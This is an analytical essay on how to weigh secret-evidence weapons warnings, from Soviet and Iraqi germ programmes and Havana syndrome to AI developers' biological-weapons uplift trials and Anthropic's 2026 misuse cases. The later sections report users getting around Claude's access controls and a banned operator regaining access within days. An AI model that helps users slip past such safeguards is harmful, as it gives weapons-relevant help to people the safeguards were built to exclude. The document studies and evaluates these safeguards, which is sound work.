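6. Do the people giving the warning say what they do not know? The 1997 estimate on Iraq did. This might raise the odds by half at most, since a fabricator can also sound modest. When the wording becomes firmer without new evidence, as it did with Curveball, readers should keep to the earlier version.

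7. Is the warning inconvenient for those giving it? The Soviet programme was an unwelcome discovery for Bush and Thatcher, and inconvenience of that kind might double the odds. A convenient warning can still be true, as Rabta was, so its convenience is a reason to ignore the speaker's confidence and look harder at the evidence.

8. How did they respond when someone could have checked? Britain let international inspectors take their own samples in Salisbury, while the United States refused an independent test of the al-Shifa soil. Inviting a capable outsider might double the odds, and refusing without a good reason might halve them. Protecting a source or withholding dangerous information can be a good reason, but often only for part of the evidence.

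These questions test the evidence for a warning, not its initial plausibility, which Jervis thinks was the main cause of the error over Iraq. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden earlier programmes and obstructed inspectors. Suppose that for these reasons a reader in 2002 put the chance of a secret germ weapons programme at 75%. Judging Curveball's story six times as likely with such a programme as without one would have raised that to about 95%, while ignoring the story would have left it at 75%. Jervis therefore argues that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion.

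The inspectors' failure to find anything before the invasion was a reason to lower the reader's starting estimate of 75%. If that failure was 40% as likely with a programme as without one, the estimate should have fallen to about 55%.

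## Unresolved cases and bias in the historical record

Of the fifteen cases in the comparison table, only al-Shifa has no verdict on its main claim. So low a share of unresolved cases is not typical of secret-evidence claims, because accusers seldom get the chance to check them. Eight of the other fourteen warnings were confirmed, but that rate of about 57% may not hold for all such warnings.

### How a claim gets a verdict

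A verdict on a threat claim usually depends on an event that breaks the other side's secrecy, and such events have little to do with how good the original evidence was. After the Soviet regime fell, Yeltsin admitted to the germ weapons programme. After the invasion of Iraq, investigators could read Curveball's personnel file. The Soviets let visitors into the laser site at Sary Shagan, and historians could read the Politburo's talking points because one official had kept copies.

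The resolved cases may over-represent true claims or false ones. True claims are easier to settle in one respect, because investigators can confirm that a country has a secret weapons plant by finding one, whereas to refute the claim they must search everywhere a plant could be. But a government with real weapons has the strongest reason to keep inspectors out, while an innocent one may let them in to clear its name, which would make false claims easier to settle. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

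Suppose governments make 40 claims, of which 20 are true and 20 are false. In one version of history, later evidence confirms 60% of the true claims and refutes 30% of the false ones. In another, it confirms 30% of the true claims and refutes 60% of the false ones.

| | Confirmed | Refuted | True share of settled claims | Still open | True share of open claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims settle more easily | 12 | 6 | 67% | 22 | 36% |
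| False claims settle more easily | 6 | 12 | 33% | 22 | 64% |

Governments were right half the time in both versions, but a historian who counted only settled claims would think them fairly reliable in one and unreliable in the other. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when they judge a test only by the patients who later had a definitive examination.

The distortion follows a simple rule:

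odds in the settled record = real odds × (share of true claims settled ÷ share of false claims settled)

Of the fourteen settled claims, eight were true and six were false. If true claims are twice as likely as false ones to be settled, only 40% of all warnings are true. If false claims are twice as likely to be settled, the figure is about 73%. This range assumes that the fourteen are a fair sample of settled claims, which they are not.

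Verification bias can also affect the comparison between types of evidence. An insider often supplies both the claim and the means of checking it, as Pasechnik did when he told Western experts which institutes to visit. True claims from insiders may therefore be confirmed more often than true inferences from photographs, which would make insiders look more reliable than they are. Corroborated claims may have a similar advantage, since several sources give later investigators more places to look.

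### Other distortions

Historians study famous failures more than successes that drew little attention. Iraq accounts for three of the fifteen cases, partly because official inquiries published so much about what went wrong there. Governments rarely order an inquiry into a warning that was right, so the correct warning about the Libyan plant at Rabta is much less useful for learning how analysts reached their conclusion.

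A successful warning can also look false, because searchers find nothing if the accused government closes its programme before they look. Iraq destroyed its germ weapons in 1991 and admitted in 1995 to having made them. Without that admission and the inspections before it, searchers in 2003 might have concluded that the weapons had never existed.

Claims that officials never made public are missing from the historical record. Some were probably too weak to use, and others were probably so strong that publishing them would have exposed a valuable source. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's allegations private at first, and might have done so for much longer if the Soviet Union had survived.

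Hindsight affects how people grade the evidence. The comparison table credits the Sverdlovsk charge with partial corroboration from satellite images. But those images did not persuade Meselson in the 1980s, and someone filling in the table then might well have written "weak". Katz and Singer had the same problem when they tested their method on Sverdlovsk, because they already knew the answer and did not expect to overturn it. The usual remedy is to have people grade the evidence without knowing the outcome, but nearly everyone who could judge the Curveball file already knows it.

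### Afghanistan and Cuba

The bee droppings and failed laboratory tests that undermined the yellow rain charge in Southeast Asia have little bearing on Afghanistan. Katz and Singer found that the reported color was yellow in only 20% of reports from Afghanistan, compared with almost 70% of those from Laos. But the Afghan claim lacks the main laboratory evidence for toxins in people, because all 26 alleged victims whom Katz and Singer list as testing positive came from Laos or Cambodia.

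The remaining evidence is mostly testimony, with some secret intelligence. Katz and Singer are impressed that people in all three countries described similar attacks and symptoms, and they think Soviet involvement is the most plausible common factor. But they acknowledge that the symptoms fitted nerve gas, riot-control agents and several other chemicals as well as toxins. The similarity is therefore weak evidence for any particular poison. Investigators who already suspected the same agent in all three countries may also have asked about the same symptoms. The claim remains unresolved, and Katz and Singer partly blame repeated government decisions to withhold evidence.

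The American charge against Cuba concerned research, which is even harder to check than an attack. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said that Cuba had "at least a limited, offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Brugger (2002) reported that Bolton introduced this claim with "Here is what we now know" and added that Cuba might be helping other countries do similar work.

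Four years earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had written only that Cuba's scientific facilities "could support" an offensive programme, at least at the research stage. NTI points out that this meant Cuba had the potential to acquire biological weapons if its leaders chose to. Much the same could be true of any country with an advanced biotechnology industry.

Carl Ford, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, had given Congress an assessment similar to Bolton's that March, so Bolton did not invent the stronger wording. But Bolton left out Ford's description of the work as only in the developmental stage, according to *Cuba's Pursuit of Biological Weapons*, the record of a June 2002 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing. Ford distinguished an "effort" from a "programme", which would have test sites, factories and specialised military units. His bureau had insisted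 on this distinction in a footnote to a 1999 intelligence estimate. According to Lewis's *Cuba BW "Program" Redux*, Ford thought by 2002 that the other agencies agreed with it.

The agencies then became less sure that Cuba had an effort at all. According to the Arms Control Association, The New York Times reported in September 2004 that a new estimate had scaled down the threat. A 2005 State Department report said that policymakers still believed in the limited effort, but that the intelligence agencies unanimously held that it was unclear whether Cuba had one or ever had.

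Bolton's claim about a Cuban biological weapons effort is unresolved, because nobody has published an inspection, document or confession that shows what Cuba was doing. *New Assessment of Cuban BW Effort*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, treated the 2004 estimate as proof that Bolton had gone too far. He had expressed more confidence than the agencies could sustain, but their loss of confidence does not refute the claim. They had just been badly wrong about Iraq, and may have corrected an error or over-corrected, as some readers did over North Korea.

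The US has since hardened its language about Cuba again. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a US report in July portrayed the Cuban threat in far more dire terms than intelligence officials and diplomats had used for decades. Without new evidence, stronger language should not change estimates of Cuban germ weapons.

### Havana syndrome

In late 2016 American diplomats in Havana began reporting ear pain, vertigo, headaches and memory loss, and hundreds of US officials have since reported similar episodes around the world. Many of them believe Russia attacked them with a directed-energy weapon, which would harm people with a beam of radio waves or other energy. For several years the US intelligence agencies were the leading sceptics, and they too relied on evidence the public could not see.

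The US intelligence agencies' most recent published assessment is the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025). Five agencies or offices thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign actor was responsible, citing sensitive intelligence, investigations of key incidents and a review of foreign weapons research. Two dissented, both with low confidence. One saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new weapon on a small number of people. The other saw the same chance that someone had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it. The Washington Times (2026) wrongly reported that both put the chance of foreign responsibility at roughly even.

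In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing Director of National Intelligence, rescinded this assessment and a similar one from 2023. Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* that her office accused the agencies of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing alternative analysis and relying on an ethically flawed medical study. It also accused them of limiting intelligence collection to protect a conclusion based on an absence of evidence. The agencies do not appear to have published a replacement, so the United States now has no official assessment of the cause.

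The accusation about collection matters because a failure to find evidence means little if nobody looked properly. Suppose a reader initially put the chance of a foreign attack at 50%. If a full search had a 60% chance of linking a real attack to a foreign state, finding no link should lower the reader's estimate to 29%. If managers had restricted the search so much that it had only a 10% chance of finding such a link, the estimate should fall only to 47%. Gabbard's office has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether the search's chance of success was closer to 60% or 10%.

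Withdrawing a sceptical assessment adds no evidence of a weapon. In July 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced that it had paid nearly $3 million in compensation and renamed its team on the incidents the Directed Energy Bio-Effects team. Neither step is evidence of a weapon either. The agencies that doubted an attack had accepted that the symptoms were genuine, and some officials had supported compensation, so the payments fit either explanation. The new name implies a cause that the evidence has not established.

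The government secretly bought a device for more than $10 million near the end of the Biden administration. According to Lillis, it emits pulsed radio waves and contains Russian components, and some officials came to believe that similar technology could have caused some of the injuries. If tests showed that it could, a weapon would be a more plausible explanation, but there would still need to be evidence that a foreign state had used one.

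The dispute continues. In an interview carried by WJCT News, *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026), television producers Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados discussed their new book, which argues that a foreign adversary used a weapon and that parts of the US government covered it up. One captured weapon or well-placed defector could confirm an attack, but refuting every alleged attack is almost impossible. Officials have said that other causes explain the vast majority of cases, but the agencies could not examine every location, so a few attacks might always remain among the unexplained cases. The council also considered whether early incidents with natural causes had inspired an adversary to develop a harassment device, which would make a later claim of attack true even though the original was false.

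### Russia's closed institutes

The State Department uses evidence from the intelligence agencies to report every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. In its April 2025 report, the department warned that Russia was conducting research that raised concerns about its compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, according to The Washington Times (2025). Zilinskas had made a stronger claim in 2016, writing that elements of the Soviet offensive programme continued in Russia.

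Russia's history justifies starting with high odds that it has an offensive biological weapons programme. It inherited a huge illegal programme, withdrew its admission that the programme was offensive, and failed to declare its Novichok nerve agents. But none of this shows what its military biologists are doing now. According to Zilinskas, Russia keeps outsiders away from both its military institutes and its anti-plague institutes, a separate network of disease laboratories. That secrecy is suspicious, but a government might also keep outsiders away from a laboratory that did only defensive work.

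This claim is also much easier to confirm than to refute. Another defector like Pasechnik could reveal a current programme. If there is no programme, Russia would have to open every suspected site to show it, and critics could still argue, as they did after the visit to Sary Shagan, that it had removed the evidence first. Claims of this kind will therefore either be confirmed or stay open. In the extreme case where no false claim can be refuted, every settled claim will be a confirmed one, even if most government claims are false.

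### Scoring every forecast

Researchers can avoid much of this bias by scoring all of an agency's forecasts, including the dull ones. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) did this with 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. It measured calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and discrimination (how well analysts separate events that happen from those that don't). The analysts did very well on both measures, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

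A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used words such as "likely" that the researchers could translate into numbers. The analysts again did very well, and their main fault was underconfidence. The researchers also tested whether the analysts did well because the topics were easy, and found no support for this. For example, the analysts were as skilful in their most authoritative judgements as in the rest.

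These results are impressive, and they count against the view that intelligence analysts are generally poor judges. They are much weaker evidence about warnings of hidden weapons. Mandel gives examples of the Canadian forecasts in Policy Options. In one, analysts thought it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. In another, they were almost certain that distrust would keep a country's temporary partnership with an armed group from becoming a stronger alliance. Analysts soon learn whether forecasts like these were right, without needing an invasion or a defector to find out. A claim about a secret factory is about something that already exists or doesn't, and the people who know the answer are trying to hide it.

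Alarming claims are also a selected group, so they can be wrong much more often than the analysts' judgments overall. Suppose an agency examines 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 20 are weapons plants, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will identify 19 of the plants but also raise false alarms about 49 innocent sites, so only 28% of its alarms will be true. Well-calibrated analysts would therefore give each alarm a low probability, but that helps the public only if officials repeat the probability. Officials removed such qualifications from the public case on Iraq.

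Intelligence reports can be difficult to score when analysts give no probabilities. A 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff bet on future events. It had readers estimate the probabilities that the reports implied. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, pointed out that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions. The scores may therefore have measured the readers' judgement as much as the reports' accuracy. Agencies could avoid this problem by recording a probability for every suspected weapons programme, including those they never announce, and releasing the list once it was safe. Even then, nobody could score the suspicions that remained unresolved.

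## AI developers' warnings about biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can test some of what AI developers warn about, whereas they cannot settle a suspicion about a closed Russian institute until someone gets inside. Researchers can give one group of novices an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how they do on the same task. They call the difference uplift, meaning how much better someone does a harmful task with a model than with other available means. Such trials help in judging warnings about what models can do, but warnings about what particular users were doing are much harder to check. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has given both kinds of warning.

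### The 2023 forecast

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that AI models might enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. He based the forecast on a study the company had done with biosecurity experts and on how quickly models were improving. Anthropic did not publish the detailed results, so the public had to trust both its account of what 2023 models could do and its forecast for later ones.

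The first well-known public experiment did not support the forecast. The research organisation RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and reported in 2024 that the plans did not differ significantly. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges this result but notes that models had since improved a great deal. RAND's teams had also used public versions of the models, which often refused to help. The experiment was reasonable evidence that those versions gave attackers little extra help with planning in 2023, but weak evidence about the later models Amodei had in mind.

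The forecast period ended in July 2026. No large-scale biological attack with AI help is publicly known, but Amodei predicted what models would make possible, not that anyone would use them. A forecast that something might become possible is also very hard to refute. Also in July, Anthropic wrote that it was treating a new model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, though not new kinds. This does not confirm the forecast, because it comes from the company that made the forecast, and a company can treat a model as dangerous without having shown that it is.

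### Claude Opus 4 and the precaution of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company had promised these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed this capability threshold, but it did not announce that the model had done so.

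Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 outside participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group scored 25% on average, the group using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group using Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet group's score. Every participant still made critical errors.

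According to Anthropic's threat analysis, uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but so close to the limit that Anthropic added the safeguards. That was sensible with groups this small. Anthropic gave a spread of 13 percentage points around both averages. If those figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the true uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes values well above the 2.8 limit.

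The company's other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for the previous model and a threshold for concern of 27. It scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where scores above 80% counted as worrying and those below 50% as reassuring. Deloitte's specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also found errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

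Anthropic did not publish the rubric or explain how it chose the thresholds. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, pointed out that five times the internet group's score of 25% would be 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a rise of 0.8 in the raw score, would also have put the group above 100%. If 100% was the maximum, no model could have reached either danger level in this trial. Publishing the rubric might help an attacker, but it is hard to see how publishing the maximum score could. Ho and Berg concluded that outsiders can do little more than take what the companies say "on trust".

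They also doubted that such tests measure the real danger. A model that does badly is probably harmless, but a high score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because written tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. They thought the published evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Yet they judged Anthropic "largely justified" in adding the safeguards, because the same evaluations could not rule out the danger.

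These two conclusions are consistent, because a precaution needs less evidence than an accusation. Samuel Berger defended the al-Shifa strike in a similar way, but officials had claimed to be confident, whereas Anthropic said it was unsure. A mistaken safeguard also does much less harm than a mistaken missile strike, although it can obstruct legitimate biologists.

Outsiders could compare Anthropic's results with those of only a few other companies. Ho and Berg found no published biological risk evaluations from four of the eight developers they examined. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial on human participants.

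### From written plans to the laboratory

A good written plan is of limited use to someone who cannot carry it out. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic biology procedures with or without Claude. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. In a later pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a genetic engineering task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials, reports that the pilot's results leaned towards the group with AI but that there were too few people to draw a conclusion.

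Active Site, a non-profit research group, then ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone on five tasks, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, the five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

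Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

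The trial is better evidence against very large uplift than against moderate uplift, because so few people in either group finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) and 47 biosecurity and virology experts to predict the results. The forecasts of 12% and 27% were also too high.

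With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. A non-significant result had a 64% chance of occurring if AI doubled those odds and about a 95% chance if AI made no difference. A reader who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower their belief in a doubling from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, belief should fall from 50% to about 22%.

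Some of the participants' experiences fit Vogel's argument that skill is harder to obtain than materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, possibly because hand movements are easier to copy from video than from text. AI users' opinion of the models fell between the second week and the eighth.

But bad advice also explains part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The task began with choosing the right pieces from a stock list, which requires computation rather than manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among those they requested. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces with a suitable method, and 12 of them succeeded.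 The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

That 41% may be too high for everyone else, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. More importantly, the analysts, who came from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that models released in 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in 2025. The Active Site result therefore offers little reassurance about current models. The reanalysis doesn't show how much those models would help, however, because correct advice does not guarantee a completed experiment. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued in October that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

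The evidence of uplift is clearest for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers 57 novices and eight sets of tasks. Ten of the novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions, and the other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, did longer coding tasks. Novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. If so, trials on novices could miss the users whom AI helps most.

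Later trials have not settled the matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* also reports its own trial, with 67 specialists and 527 teams playing the attacker. Overall uplift was below the study's threshold, and biology was the area of least concern. Anthropic's 2026 virology trial of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggested greater uplift. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's evaluations, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using the model as an agent, which can carry out several steps by itself. People helped by the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 among users of an earlier Claude model.

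Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial comparing the developer's model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3. A small group of novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with one of the two models. Reflection acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work.

Comparing a new model with an existing one shows how much releasing it would add to the risk, which is what a company wants to know when deciding on a release. But this comparison can hide a gradual increase. If each of ten successive models raised novices' success rate by 10% relative to the model before, no single increase would look alarming, yet novices using the tenth model would succeed 2.6 times as often as those with no model.

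Nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the help a real attacker would get. Ho and Berg noted that a trial may overstate it because the trial supplies a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or understate it because an attacker could be far more determined and work for years. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

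### Five research projects and their headlines

Trials measure what people can do with a model, so they don't show what anyone is trying to do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons.

One of the five cases was a grant application for work at a military research institute to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. Claude's safety filter blocked the request. In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu that had adapted to mammals. A third user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two cases involved computer-based work on venoms and toxins,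 mostly with stated medical aims.

Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and some details of the agents and techniques. It said the people involved were working scientists whom publicity could harm, and added, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It judged the help in the bird flu case to be "primarily clerical", partly because its filters had confined the researcher to weaker models. Opus 5 gave more help to the person who wrote the smallpox-family application, but that person may have been able to write it without AI. The fact that drafting took an hour proves that the model saved time, but it doesn't prove that the person lacked the skill to do the work alone.

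In the company's view, the cases showed that state-linked researchers in countries of concern were doing significant work with both peaceful and harmful uses, and were routinely getting around its access controls. It said the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

Some headlines were much stronger. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) stayed fairly close to the company's wording. Campbell's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026) dropped the qualification. Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) presented research with a possible military use as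 an attempt to make a weapon, although its summary mentioned only "potentially dangerous biological research". By contrast, Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quoted the sentence about imminence.

Like the headline writers, Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed Anthropic's account before publication, went further than the company. In Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. In the same article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Weber also said that Russia, China and North Korea were still developing biological weapons. That belief may be a reason to start with higher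 odds that such research is meant for weapons, but the five cases did not reveal it.

The word "blocked" overstated what the safeguards did. Claude's filter stopped the original chikungunya request, but the operator of the service behind it regained access within days of a ban, and Claude later helped edit some of the research group's papers. The filter did not block the smallpox-family application, and the work on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts. The company says this follows from the filter's design, which is meant to keep known mass-casualty weapons out of novices' reach, not to judge experts' motives.

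Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doubted that anyone could judge those motives from the published evidence. *Anthropic report: could AI + synthetic biology = bioweapons?* (Gounder, 2026) quotes him as saying "it is not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme. He pointed out that the viruses cause natural disease and that the US military also funds research on infections that threaten its troops. To judge the purpose, he would want to see the scientists' publications, their funding, their institutions' affiliations, and other evidence that the country had a weapons programme. Anthropic withheld much of the information outsiders would need to look for this evidence.

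For a similar reason, the researchers' disguised accounts are weak evidence. Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries, so a vaccine researcher there would have to hide their identity as carefully as a weapons researcher to use it. Another expert, whom Gounder does not name, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate scientists wanting the same help as colleagues elsewhere. One researcher's instruction to keep the identity of certain toxins vague in progress reports is somewhat more suspicious, but scientists also conceal unpublished work from competitors.

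Anthropic compared the problem to Biopreparat, where most staff did not know the work's real purpose. It argued that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, because a skilled user would make the work look beneficial. The history supports this point, but using it as a rule for judging evidence is dangerous. If both suspicious and innocent-looking requests count as signs of a weapons programme, no request could count as evidence against one, which is the mistake analysts made over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

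Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not publish a similar count for American or European laboratories, so readers cannot tell whether the worrying projects were unusually common or simply reflect what virologists everywhere ask about.

### Scoring the warnings

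The verdicts on existence, scale, purpose and imminence differ, as they did for the older claims. Existence means that models give real help in the two warnings about capability, and that the research took place as described in the five cases.

| | Forecast of 2023 | Opus 4 precaution, 2025 | Five cases, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Confirmed for computer-based tasks; unresolved for a whole attack | Confirmed for computer-based tasks; unresolved for laboratory work | Plausible, but no public independent confirmation |
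| Scale | Unresolved | Unresolved | Limited in the bird flu case, by Anthropic's own estimate; otherwise unclear |
| Purpose | No particular attacker alleged | No particular attacker alleged | Unresolved; Anthropic did not allege intent to harm |
| Imminence | Two to three years; not shown | Not claimed | Expressly not claimed |

The warning about Opus 4 does best on the historical cues. Anthropic had direct access to the model, and an outside firm graded the plans. The trial had a control group, so it could have failed to show uplift, as RAND's had two years before. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans were a weak substitute for real conditions. It also helped fund the Active Site trial, which could have publicly contradicted it and partly did. These are good reasons to believe that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but much weaker reasons to believe that those people could have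 made a weapon, because the laboratory trial, the closest test of that ability, did not clearly find it.

Amodei's forecast is weaker because in 2023 it rested largely on unpublished work and an extrapolation, and nobody outside had a comparable result. Later trials with computer-based tasks give it some independent support, but they don't support its timing, since no public trial has shown that a model can guide a novice through every stage of an attack. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% of more than 100 national security experts surveyed in 2026 thought AI already meaningfully increased the likelihood of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. The experts may have relied partly on the companies' own warnings, so their agreement adds less evidence than their number suggests.

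Anthropic had the most direct access to evidence in the September cases, but these cases are also the least corroborated. The company could read users' requests and drafts but could not see the laboratory work itself. Weber and another outside reviewer, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, read the account before its release, which is not the same as independently examining the conversations. The many news stories all derive from that one publication. Anthropic says it shared findings with affected AI developers and government authorities, but none of them appears to have published a confirmation. Protecting scientists who may be innocent justifies keeping their names from the public, but it is a poor reason to withhold the records from a few vetted outsiders who could judge whether the summaries were fair.

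Whether a warning helps or hurts the company could also change the odds, but developers have incentives in both directions, and these need separate treatment. In any case, the wording of the 2026 account deserves some credit. Anthropic stated that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a "sophisticated user". This is consistent with its earlier worry about Opus 4, which concerned people with only basic training. Volz's summary omitted "sophisticated", which made the company appear to have withdrawn that worry.

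Sceptics are therefore right that outsiders cannot verify the most alarming reading of these warnings, but safeguards need not wait for verification, as Ho and Berg argue. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, its results came out the following February, and the explanation of the models' mistakes followed in November 2026. By then developers had replaced the models that participants used. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the trial, recommends repeating such studies about every six months and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

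## Why AI developers differ from intelligence agencies

Anthropic owns Claude, sells access to it, designs many of the tests and publishes the results, whereas the CIA did not own the Soviet laboratories it warned about. Anthropic can therefore examine its subject more closely than almost any agency could examine a hidden weapon, but it also has more to gain or lose from what it reports.

### Motives in both directions

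Governments had reasons both to exaggerate threats and to play them down. After missing Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, US agencies feared another surprise. The Pentagon cited Soviet lasers while asking for money to develop similar ones. But the White House pressed the CIA to accept a lower count of enemy fighters in Vietnam, and officials kept quiet about the uranium on North Korea's tubes partly because the news would have complicated negotiations.

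Both motives can shape a single announcement by an AI company. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained why the company had launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. It said the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift". This warning was also good advertising, since much of the skill that would help an attacker would also help a drug company. In the same announcement, Anthropic loosened the block, so that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model, and promised vetted researchers fuller access later. It added that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

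The claim of uplift may still be true. Anthropic probably believed its warning, since the original block annoyed paying customers and a company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning without it. But the block does not show that the warning was right.

Critics also accuse developers of using fear to obtain laws that burden their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting smaller companies from California's AI safety law.

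The legislation that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June offers a partial check on this reply. It would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, which counts against the simplest version of the charge. The proposal also says that obeying a federal law should not shield a company from liability under state law, which a company seeking only to protect itself would be unlikely to propose.

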